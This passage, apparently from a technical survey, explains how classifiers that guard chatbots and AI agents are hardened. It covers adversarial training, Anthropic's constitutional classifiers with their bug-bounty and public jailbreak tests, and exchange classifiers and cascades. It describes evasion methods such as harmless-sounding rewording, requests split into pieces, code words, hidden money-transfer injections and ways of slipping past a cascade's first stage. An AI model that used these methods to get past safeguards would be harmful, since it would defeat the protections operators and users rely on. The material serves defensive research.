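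The low figure is therefore good evidence that beating the similarity check alone isn't enough, but weak evidence that the system would withstand someone who rewrote prompts in response to its final decision. Some of the main results also suggest that such feedback would help an attacker. The system detected every prompt from several attacks built on fixed templates, but only 70–77% and 78–91% of the prompts from two attacks that revise their prompts according to the chatbot's responses. Those two attacks achieved this without any feedback from the guard.

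## Does finetuning on evasive examples make a classifier robust?

Adversarial training means finetuning a classifier on evasive versions of texts, with their correct labels. It usually makes the classifier harder to fool with the kinds of changes in its training data, but helps less against other kinds. It can also make the classifier flag harmless texts that contain the same changes. The EvoHarmBench study didn't try adversarial training.

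### Training on the worst permitted change

Researchers usually write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training text, y is its label, f_θ is the classifier with weights θ, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training texts. A(x) is the set of all versions of x that an attacker could use without losing the message. The inner step searches this set for the version with the highest loss. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that version. A different version may then have the highest loss, so the search is repeated.

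The forum's simple spam filter had a bias of −3 and weights of 2 for "free", 2.5 for "prize" and 1 for "click". Suppose A(x) lets the spammer misspell one of these words in a message that contains all three. Misspelling "click" gives a score of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20, misspelling "free" gives 0.62 and 0.47, and misspelling "prize" gives 0.50 and 0.69. The inner step selects the misspelled "prize" because it has the highest loss.

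The outer step now pushes the score up more than six times as hard as it would for the original post, because the slope p − y is −0.5 instead of −0.08. But the filter has no weight for the misspelled word, so the step can only raise the bias and the weights of "free" and "click". A harmless post that says "click here for a free guide" will then score higher too. A finetuned language model can do better by learning that the misspelling stands for "prize", but it could also reduce the loss on this one post by giving higher scores to posts with "free" and "click".

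Developers limit this side effect by training on ordinary texts at the same time. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, control the balance with a mixing weight α between 0 and 1:

L = α × L(evasive) + (1 − α) × L(ordinary)

At α = 0, this is ordinary finetuning. A higher α gives more weight to catching evasive texts and less to preserving the classifier's old behaviour.

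### Why text is harder than images

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, where the inner step, finding examples that fool the classifier, is fairly easy. A program can change every pixel slightly, and capping the size of the change is enough to keep the picture looking the same. The program uses the gradient of the loss, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, to decide whether to raise or lower that pixel's value.

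Words can't change by 1%, as numbers can. The gradient shows which way to move the numbers that represent a word, but the new numbers usually don't match any real word. The program therefore has to try replacement words, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. A 20-word post with ten alternatives for each word has more than 10²⁰ versions.

Limiting the size of a change doesn't preserve the meaning either. Replacing one letter turns "now" into "not", while a rewrite that shares no words with the original can keep its meaning. A(x) therefore has no simple definition for text, and developers have to use a sample of changes that they hope is representative.

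### Where the evasive examples come from

The cheapest way to get evasive examples is to skip the text and perturb its numerical representation. The program adds a small vector δ to the numbers that the classifier receives and picks the δ that most raises the loss, with each entry capped at ε. A common shortcut takes a single step:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

This method changes the numbers that represent a text, much as one might change the pixel values of an image. It is fast enough to repeat for every batch of training data, but the changed numbers may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write.

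Another option is to have a language model rewrite harmful texts. The results are real sentences, and the model can change the style of a whole passage, which swapping single words can't do. But this method normally produces a varied sample of rewrites without searching for the one the classifier is most likely to get wrong. Some rewrites will also lose the harmful meaning.

The third source is people who try to fool the current classifier. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Emily Dinan and colleagues had crowdworkers write offensive messages that the classifier would mark as safe, then retrained it on those messages, and repeated this for three rounds. The workers used less profanity than ordinary offensive data contains, because the classifier already caught profanity. The retrained classifiers resisted such attacks considerably better than earlier systems.

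Bertie Vidgen and colleagues extended this approach to hate speech in *Learning from the Worst* (2021). Over four rounds, trained annotators wrote about 40,000 texts, including about 15,000 altered versions of other texts. Some alterations changed the correct label, so the classifier couldn't rely on the words that stayed the same. Models from later rounds were harder for the annotators to trick and also did better on HateCheck, which the annotators hadn't written. People can find weaknesses that no existing program looks for, but they are slow and expensive, and each round covers only the tricks its annotators think of.

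### Perturbed numbers and rewritten text compared

Liu and colleagues tested two of these sources on the same classifier, which protects AI agents from prompt injection. These agents carry out tasks by reading documents and using tools such as email. The classifier tries to delete hidden instructions, such as one to send money to a stranger, before the agent reads them. A fixed encoder represents each sentence by its content and by the difference it makes to the document and the user's request. A small network then scores the sentence. Adversarial training changed only this network.

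For the perturbation version, Liu and colleagues took one step in the direction that raised the loss, and recalculated the perturbation as the network changed. For the rewriting version, they asked a language model for three rewrites of each malicious instruction in each of seven styles. They generated the rewrites once, before training, and didn't check which ones fooled the classifier.

The test used a much stronger attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rewrote each instruction over six rounds with feedback after each round on whether the attack had worked. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. "Tasks done" is the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present. This share falls when the classifier deletes harmless sentences that the agent needs.

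| α | Perturbations: tasks done | Perturbations: attacks succeeded | Rewrites: tasks done | Rewrites: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| 0.005 | 57.7% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

Without any defence, the agent completed 65.8% of the tasks and 52.5% of the attacks succeeded. Most of the protection came from the ordinary classifier, and adversarial training stopped many of the attacks that still got through. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 without adversarial training didn't reduce attacks as much, and Liu and colleagues found that 7.3% still succeeded.

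The two sources gave similar results up to α = 0.01. This is surprising, since the perturbations needn't correspond to any real text, and it suggests that perturbations, which take less work to produce, can be good enough. The result may depend on the design, though, because the perturbations changed the encoder's summary of a whole sentence, and the summaries of a sentence's rewordings are probably fairly close together.

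Tiny values of α had large effects, probably because the classifier already classified the ordinary texts correctly. The loss on those texts was close to zero, so the evasive texts determined most of each update even with a weight of 1%.

On AgentDyn, a set of longer and more complex tasks, task completion fell much more. At α = 0.05, it fell from 36.7% to 3–7%, while attack success fell from 8.6% to between 1.6% and 2.9%. The drop in attack success alone doesn't show that the classifier is robust, because one that deleted nearly everything would also stop most attacks. At α = 0.005, the agent completed about 26% of its tasks, but attacks succeeded about 8% of the time, hardly less than without adversarial training.

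The size of these losses is uncertain because the AgentDyn figures are noisy. Raising the threshold to 0.75 should make the classifier delete fewer sentences, but the share of completed tasks fell from 36.7% to 23.3%. The best α also varied by task. On banking tasks, adversarial training reduced attacks with almost no loss of completed tasks, while on tasks involving the code-sharing site GitHub it greatly reduced task completion and prevented few attacks. An operator would have to tune α on its own traffic.

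### When evasive examples lose their meaning

Programs that generate evasive texts often remove the harmful meaning along with the signs of it. One program changed "incompetent" to "capable" in a complaint about leaders. The altered text keeps its original "toxic" label, so a classifier trained on it learns to flag praise.

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025), in *TaeBench*, tried to remove such examples before training. They ran 25 attack programs on toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and Twitter, which produced about 937,000 altered comments. They then removed duplicates and comments with bad grammar or unnatural wording, and kept only those that two models both classified as toxic. About 265,000 comments, or 28%, remained. In samples of 200, human annotators judged 88.5% of the comments to be toxic before filtering and 94.2% after.

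Zhu and colleagues then trained two classifiers, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and Detoxify (an open-source toxicity classifier), on ordinary Wikipedia comments with different additions. "Missed" in the table is the share of filtered evasive comments that the classifier did not flag. "False alarms" is the share of altered harmless comments that it flagged. The same 25 programs had changed these harmless comments until a classifier called them toxic.

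| Added to ordinary comments | DistilBERT: missed | DistilBERT: false alarms | Detoxify: missed | Detoxify: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Unfiltered evasive comments | 16.6% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Filtered evasive comments | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Filtered, plus altered harmless comments | 12.7% | 65.5% | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| The same, with the harmless ones repeated | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

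Adversarial training greatly reduced misses. Training on the same number of unfiltered comments worked nearly as well as training on filtered ones, probably because most of the unfiltered comments were still toxic.

Including altered harmless comments in the training data mattered more. Without them, Detoxify's false alarms rose from 1.6% to over 20%, because every altered text it trained on was toxic and it could treat the alteration itself as a sign of harm. Karne's guard had the same problem when its only indirect examples were harmful. Adding about 1,500 altered harmless comments hardly helped, because the training data contained nearly 198,000 toxic ones. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the harmless comments often enough to balance the two groups, Detoxify's false alarms fell to 4.0% and its misses stayed at 22.9%.

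A developer who tested only on ordinary comments after adversarial training could easily conclude that it had done almost no harm, because both classifiers' F1 scores on those comments stayed within about two points of their original values in every version. False alarms on altered text matter even when nobody is attacking, because real users also make typing errors and use slang.

An operator would probably see a smaller fall in misses in practice. The test comments were new, but they came from the same 25 programs as the training comments. Zhu and colleagues had also generated them in advance against other classifiers, so no attacker searched for weaknesses in the retrained ones.

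### Does the protection carry over to other kinds of evasion?

Chai and colleagues assumed a better-informed attacker, one who knows how the classifier works, and found a much smaller benefit. They tested BERT on tweets about news events, some of which were rumours. Their four attacks changed characters, replaced words with synonyms, rephrased passages with a language model, or combined changes at several levels. The attacks succeeded 44–75% of the time against ordinary BERT, 40–63% after standard adversarial training, and 44–72% after training on perturbed representations.

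These gains are far below those in *TaeBench*, likely because the attacker knows the classifier and because the rumour dataset has only about 5,100 training tweets. Averaging BERT's scores over several rewrites of each tweet worked much better and brought the range down to 16–32%. This is the looser kind of normalisation that Chai and colleagues proposed.

Chai and colleagues also built a larger system that combines these rewrites with five classifiers and a network that weights their scores. They trained it on three of the attacks and kept the combined attack for testing. The attacks used in training succeeded 10.6% of the time and the new one 13.2%, compared with 13.6% and 16.8% without adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore reduced success rates by three to four points, including on the new attack. But this was a fairly easy test of generalisation, because the new attack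 combined levels of change that had already appeared separately in training. Using BERT alone instead of all five classifiers raised the new attack's success rate to 30.7%, a much bigger difference than adversarial training made.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested more distant kinds of change on models that rank search results and models that score chatbot replies. None of these models detects harmful text, but someone can similarly edit a text to get a score it doesn't deserve. The table shows the results for rerankers, which sort the pages a search has found. An edit attack succeeded if it moved an irrelevant page to the top within 512 steps. An insertion attack succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant page raised its score.

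| Extra training | Edits: success (average steps) | Inserted sentence: success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% (122) | 21.1% |
| Simple edits to characters and words | 75.6% (270) | 23.0% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 21.1% |
| All methods except paraphrases | 80.8% (273) | 0.3% |

Training on edits more than doubled the number of steps an edit attack needed but gave no protection against inserted sentences. Training on insertions almost eliminated the vulnerability to insertions but generally didn't help against edits. However, reward models, which score chatbot replies, did become harder to attack with edits after training on insertions. The safest approach for a developer is still to train on each kind of change that matters, and the combined method did this without making the rerankers worse at ordinary searches.

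High attack success rates after training don't mean that the training failed. Tamber and colleagues let the edit attack search very widely, with up to 256 candidates at each step, to compare how many steps each model withstood. A platform that limits how often someone can post might benefit from doubling the number of steps an attack needs, even if a patient attacker would eventually succeed.

### Why paraphrases helped in one study and not in another

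Paraphrase training was the weakest method Tamber and colleagues tried, so they left it out when they combined methods. This seems to conflict with Karne's finding that training on matched rewordings raised Qwen3Guard's recall from 0.24 to 0.89 on the requests the chatbot answered.

The most important difference between the studies is probably what they tested on. Karne trained and tested on rewordings at the same three levels of explicitness, written by the same model. Tamber and colleagues trained on paraphrases but tested on misspellings, swapped words and inserted text. Their results show that training on paraphrases doesn't protect a model against those changes, but not whether it protects against rewording. Training on paraphrases did help in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the attacker also used rewrites.

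The training examples also differed in how much a model could learn from them. Before finetuning, Qwen3Guard gave many indirect requests low scores, so each of these produced a large loss and a strong correction. Tamber and colleagues did not specifically look for paraphrases that the model misjudged, and a model learns little from a text and its paraphrase if it already gives them similar scores. The loss that Tamber and colleagues added also penalised only the difference between the two scores, while Karne labelled every rewording as harmful or harmless.

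The tasks may also matter. Rewording a page rarely changes its relevance to a search, so ranking models may already handle paraphrases well. Guards have learned to associate blunt wording with harm, and finetuning on reworded examples can correct that specific error.

### Does a larger model or more training settle it?

Developers could also keep attacking the classifier and retraining it until attacks stop working. In 2024, Howe, Zajac and colleagues at the research organisation FAR AI automated this process in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*. They finetuned Pythia models to detect spam and do three other simple classification tasks. A program then added ten tokens to the end of each text and searched for tokens that changed the verdict. Each round added 200 successful attacks to a training set that began with 2,000 ordinary texts, for up to 30 rounds.

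Larger models became robust after fewer examples and ended up harder to fool. After training on randomly chosen tokens, they also generalised better to a much stronger attack that uses gradients to choose its tokens. That attack's success rate fell below 25% within four rounds for models with more than 100 million parameters, but was still around 70% or higher after ten rounds for smaller models.

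Larger models also take more compute to train, so a small model can be the better choice when compute is limited. Eight rounds of finetuning made a model with 18 million parameters more robust than four rounds made one with 45 million, and used slightly less compute. With enough rounds, though, the larger model became more robust than the smaller one.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, covered six classification tasks, a second family of models and another attack. It confirmed that size alone doesn't make a classifier robust. Without adversarial training, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

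Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the relationship is roughly a straight line with slope s:

attacker's compute ∝ (defender's compute)^s

If s is 1, doubling the training compute doubles the compute an attack needs. If s is 0.5, the defender has to quadruple the training compute to double what the attacker needs. On the spam task, s was below 1 for every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, so the attacker gains an advantage when both sides increase their compute at the same rate.

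A defender trains the classifier once, while the attacker in these experiments has to run a new search for every text. Larger models also started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues beyond the models they tested. Their attacks only appended 10 or 25 tokens to an otherwise unchanged text, so the measured slope may not apply to a spammer who rewrites the whole message.

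## Can the training data be generated from written rules?

Adversarial training starts from a collection of harmful texts, but for some harms hardly any real examples exist. A developer can instead write down what is forbidden and have a language model produce the examples. Anthropic published the best-known version of this method in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies, trained largely on synthetic text. A language model generated that text from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden categories.

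The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that defeat a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Someone with no training who wanted to build a weapon would need correct answers to many questions and couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. A jailbreak that works occasionally would therefore be much less useful to them than one that nearly always works.

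A constitution for the forum might forbid asking for a fee to release a nonexistent prize, but permit selling second-hand phones and quoting a scam to warn others. Anthropic's constitution for chemical weapons has a short forbidden list and more than a hundred permitted categories.

### From rules to examples

The process has five steps:

1. A language model writes prompts for each category, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
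2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The developers make varied copies of the remaining texts. They translate them, paraphrase them, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, or combine several of these changes. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
4. In automated red teaming, a model receives descriptions of known attack styles and invents new attacks, including long conversations.
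5. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless prompts and replies, which Anthropic collected from contractors.

Sharma and colleagues generated the examples with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. An ordinary chatbot is a poor choice for this. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which presents open-source software for generating data from a policy, warns that a model asked for "unsafe" examples tends to follow its own safety training instead of the target policy. Such a model also often writes harmless examples that don't test anything, and training on these leads to over-refusal.

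Safety training can also make a model a worse starting point for a classifier. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked best when it had only been pretrained, probably because further training had taught the other versions a standard of harm that conflicted with the constitution.

More data, more kinds of rewriting and larger models generally raised recall at a fixed false positive rate. Automated red teaming was less reliable. Many of the generated attacks got a harmful reply that didn't answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept an attack only if the reply overlapped enough with what a helpful-only model would have said when asked the question directly. They balanced these attacks with a similar number of harmless questions about the same subjects. Together the two groups usually made up less than 2% of the training data.

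Even that didn't always help, since hard negatives are useful only if they are harmless under the policy. Sharma and colleagues left this data out of a later version of the system because the "harmless" questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy.

### Why the permitted categories matter

Suppose the forum's constitution listed only scams. Nearly all the synthetic text about phones and prizes would then be harmful, while the harmless examples would come from general conversation. A classifier could separate the two by topic and would then give high scores to honest phone advertisements. To keep false positives down, the operator would have to raise the threshold and let more scams through.

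Sharma and colleagues tested this by training classifiers with and without data from the permitted categories, using the same pool of ordinary harmless text for both. Adding the permitted categories improved robustness by more than 40%, so ordinary harmless text could not replace examples near the boundary.

The permitted list for the chemical-weapons classifier covers harmless chemistry, harmless subjects unrelated to chemistry, and harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing scams. Removing any of these groups made the classifiers worse. Phishing requests are labelled "harmless" because this classifier has to recognise only one kind of harm, and Claude's own training is supposed to deal with the rest. The classifier's recall therefore doesn't measure how well the whole system catches scams.

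Written rules also make mistakes easier to correct. When an early classifier kept flagging a type of harmless question, the developers could add that type to the permitted list, generate examples and retrain. Preliminary experiments suggested that this reduced false positives. Generating examples is much quicker than finding and labelling real ones, but the classifier still has to be retrained, whereas Llama Guard's policy can be changed without retraining.

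### Judging a reply before it is finished

Chatbots usually display a reply while they are writing it. A classifier that ran only on the finished reply would either delay the whole reply or flag it after the user had read it. Anthropic's output classifier instead gives a new score after every token, as the streaming version of Qwen3Guard does. The score estimates from the text so far whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as the score passes the threshold.

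For a reply of T tokens, the training loss is:

L = λ × L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T

Here y is the label of the whole reply, p_k is the classifier's score after the first k tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy. L_next is the next-token prediction loss used in pretraining. It is a regulariser, weighted by λ, that discourages the model from fitting the labels too closely.

Every prefix gets the label of the whole reply, even if the prefix is harmless. Suppose many training replies begin with "Here is a message you could send", and 10% of them turn out to be scams. The loss at that point is lowest if the classifier gives a score of 0.10. As more of the reply appears, the score can move towards 0 or 1.

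p_k can be either the score at token k alone or the highest score at any token up to k. The choice matters when the score rises and then falls. Suppose a harmless warning about the phone scam scores 0.1 at the start, 0.8 when it quotes the scam, and 0.4 at the end. Using the score at the last token alone, the loss there is −ln(1 − 0.4) = 0.51. Using the running maximum, it is −ln(1 − 0.8) = 1.61, because the highest score so far is still 0.8.

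The running maximum is closer to real use. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would have cut the warning off at the quotation, and a lower score later on couldn't undo that. But only the highest-scoring token then receives a correction, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues started with separate scores and moved gradually to the running maximum:

p_k = (1 − ω) × (score at k) + ω × (highest score up to k)

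The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Both the prompt classifier and the reply classifier were more accurate when they gave their verdict as a predicted word, as generative guards do. Sharma and colleagues used that method for prompts but gave the reply classifier a classification head, which made streaming simpler but reduced accuracy somewhat.

A streaming classifier can also flag a harmful reply too late. Sharma and colleagues measured this by cutting off each blocked reply at the token where its score passed the threshold, then having a language model check the text the user would already have seen. In 117 of about 10,000 attacks (1.17%), that text already contained a harmful answer.

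The reply classifier is also vulnerable because it doesn't see the prompt. If a user agreed on a code with the chatbot, the coded reply would mean nothing on its own. Sharma and colleagues trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up such codes. Anthropic's 2026 successor reads the prompt and the reply together.

### Two systems and two kinds of test

The 2025 paper reports its main results for two different systems, and it is easy to combine the best figures from each by mistake.

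| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Starting model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku (smaller) |
| Main test | People trying to break it | A prepared set of attacks |
| Result | No universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 or more hours | Over 95% of attacks refused, against 14% without classifiers |
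| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively participated. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and a program compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

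None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. At a level of detail similar to that model's, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant answered six across several reports.

Many reports partly succeeded, though. Nine got at least half the detail on more than six questions, and over 30 did so on the easiest question. During Anthropic's later public test, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the focus on universal jailbreaks. He argued that a method that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

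Whether he is right depends on how many answers an attacker needs. In a simple model by Sharma and colleagues, a person has a 95% chance of completing a step with full instructions and 50% with half the detail. Based on their best participant's results, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full instructions for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing a ten-step process falls from 60% without the classifiers to 7% with them. For a single step, it falls only from 95% to 77%, so the classifiers would do little against harms that need just one answer.

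Sharma and colleagues assume that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and that nobody can recover from a failed step by asking again. They present the model as an illustration, not an estimate.

They also think many of the best-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had found weaknesses in the automatic grading. One of the two main strategies in the strongest reports was to reword the questions to sound harmless. None of the successful attacks used well-known jailbreaks that keep the harmful aim explicit. This fits Karne's finding that guards do worst on mildly worded requests.

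The bigger problem with the prototype is that it refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so it may have stopped attackers partly because it refused so many requests in general. Sharma and colleagues later used the same constitution to build an improved version, which had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. The new version also blocked more of a sample of the participants' prompts than the prototype did, but the participants had written those prompts against the prototype and had no chance to revise them for the new version.

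### What the later system cost

Sharma and colleagues tested the later system against a prepared set of attacks on ten questions about chemical weapons. They built the attacks by combining published jailbreaks, tricks that Anthropic's own testers had found, and changes to the text such as translation. They kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. The held-out set contained 5,681 attacks that used methods absent from the training data, and some were designed specifically to get past classifiers.

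This test is harder than a random held-out sample, but it is still fixed. No single method of altering the text got answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds to catch as many attacks in their collection as possible within limits on false positives, so the 95% may be slightly optimistic.

Refusals rose by about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, notes that the difference wasn't statistically significant. The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model, based on Anthropic's prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model doing the same job from written instructions alone, cost more, missed more attacks and refused more harmless conversations, which is a good argument for finetuning.

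Most people never ask a chatbot about chemistry, so the average understates the effect on those who do. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless questions at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the errors were partly due to Haiku's limited ability in chemistry.

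### The public test

Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. The other two used methods that didn't meet the contest's definition of universal.

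In the public test, people found a universal jailbreak with about as much work as the prototype had withstood. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions, classifiers and rules all differed. In the prototype test, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and then make one more attempt. In the public test, they got feedback from an automatic grader as they worked.

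Anthropic argues that this made the test easier than a real attack, because someone who wanted to build a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out if they worked. It also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, while in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against new attacks. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker wouldn't be limited to a week.

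Outsiders carried out most of the attacks in these two tests, but Anthropic chose the questions, wrote the grading rules and decided what counted as a universal jailbreak. In its announcement, Anthropic says that Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK AI Safety Institute tested other prototypes, but it doesn't give the results.

### Does synthetic text resemble real text?

Synthetic examples may be tidier or more predictable than what people write, so a classifier could do well on generated tests and badly in use. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) trained classifiers only on synthetic data and tested them on both synthetic and human-curated examples, although its rules concern customer service, AI planning and health compliance instead of weapons.

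Their generator receives a rule and a label and writes a case close to the boundary. One model, the advocate, argues that the label is right, while several judges examine the case. If the judges don't all agree with the label, the generator rewrites the case using their objections. The system discards the case after too many failures.

The table shows the accuracy of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, before and after finetuning on this data.

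| Rule | Human-curated: before | after | Synthetic: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to repeated messages | 52% | 96% | 60% | 93% |
| Don't reveal employees' locations | 70% | 87% | 85% | 98% |
| Follow the instructions for a plan | 52% | 93% | 53% | 98% |
| Comply with health rules | 80% | 89% | 91% | 99% |

After finetuning, the model scored 5 to 11 points lower on human-curated text than on synthetic text for three of the four rules. This is probably because the synthetic tests were easier, not because the model had learned quirks of the synthetic data. It already did worse on the human-curated examples for those rules before finetuning, and the gap shrank for two of them. The gains from training carried over well to the human-curated text, but a developer with only synthetic tests would overestimate the final accuracy.

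Each test set had at most 200 examples, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Also, nobody was trying to evade these classifiers.

### An open version

Anthropic hasn't released the weights of the classifiers in the 2025 paper. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that its developers at Astroware AI call the first open-weights implementation of the method. It has 0.8-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions, which check prompts but not replies. The developers used a constitution covering 2,940 subcategories of harmful and harmless text to produce about 1.23 million training prompts.

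For each forbidden subcategory, the generator also writes harmless prompts on the same subject with much of the same vocabulary. Both harmful and harmless prompts include disguises such as role-play and unusual formatting, so the classifier can't infer the label from the disguise alone. The generator also imitates the length and tone of prompts from existing datasets to make the text less tidy.

Augmentation can easily create a new shortcut. For an early version of the classifier, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly harmful. The developers then translated the matching harmless prompts as well.

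On seven public benchmarks, the smaller model had an average F1 of 90.9, higher than that of much larger open guards, and a false positive rate of 4.3%. Four of the benchmarks come from datasets whose training portions also supplied text for *HaloGuard 1.0*, which probably raised its scores. The developers reviewed many of the remaining errors against their own constitution and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses they examined were mistakes in the benchmark labels. Some clearly were, such as a joke request labelled harmful, but a classifier will look better when its developers grade it by the rules used to generate its training data.

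These are fixed tests of ordinary classification. They support the claim that a small open model can learn a detailed policy from mostly synthetic data, but they don't replicate Anthropic's result on universal jailbreaks.

The model did much worse in a multilingual test. The smaller version flagged 22% of harmless prompts in English, 69% in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian languages. The larger version still flagged 61% in Indic languages and 53% in Southeast Asian languages. The developers blame thin training data in these languages, including a low share of harmful examples. The low share can't be the whole explanation, because it was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the smaller version's false positive rate was about the same as in English.

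## What is gained by reading the whole exchange and combining classifiers?

Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and the reply classifier never saw the prompt. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that attackers could exploit this separation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the prompt and the reply each look harmless when judged alone. The harmful request may be scattered in pieces through the prompt, and the reply may use code words that only the prompt explains, such as "cupcake" for a free phone.

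These attacks also make the chatbot worse at its task. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of very difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. This gap suggests that people could find other attacks that reduce its accuracy less.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the chatbot writes, it scores the prompt and the growing reply together every few tokens. It keeps its earlier computations in memory, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each new score.

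A harmful request split into pieces often becomes recognisable once the chatbot starts to answer, because the chatbot has to put the pieces together. A coded word in the reply is also easier to interpret alongside the prompt that defines it. Anthropic's existing prompt classifier, finetuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well when it read the reply too, so Anthropic didn't need a new training method. The change increased the compute used for classification by half, because the old reply classifier had been a smaller model.

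Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for breaking each system. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older design with 695,000 queries and two in the exchange classifier with 226,000, about half as many per query. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the people who found them. Only one strategy worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The two systems protected different chatbots, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, but Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

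### Saving the expensive classifier for suspicious cases

A cascade can reduce the computation needed. A classifier that uses little computation checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. A false alarm at the first stage wastes some computation but doesn't block anyone, so the operator can set a low threshold there.

If checking one exchange with the second stage costs 1, the average cost per exchange is:

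cost = c + e

Here c is the compute used by the first stage, as a fraction of the second stage's, and e is the share of exchanges it escalates. Anthropic's first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The average per exchange was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, less than half the compute needed to check everything with the second stage.

The first stage accounts for 77% of the average cost of 0.43. Halving the first stage's cost would therefore lower the average to 0.27, while halving the escalation rate would lower it only to 0.38.

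The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from newer models and faster software. Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated second stage alone used three times less compute than the original. The cascade therefore accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the simple formula predicts.

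A cascade can't catch anything that its first stage misses, so an attacker can evade it by finding wording that the first stage classifies as harmless. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 90% of those, overall recall is 88%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks its own testers had collected.

### Reading the protected model's activations

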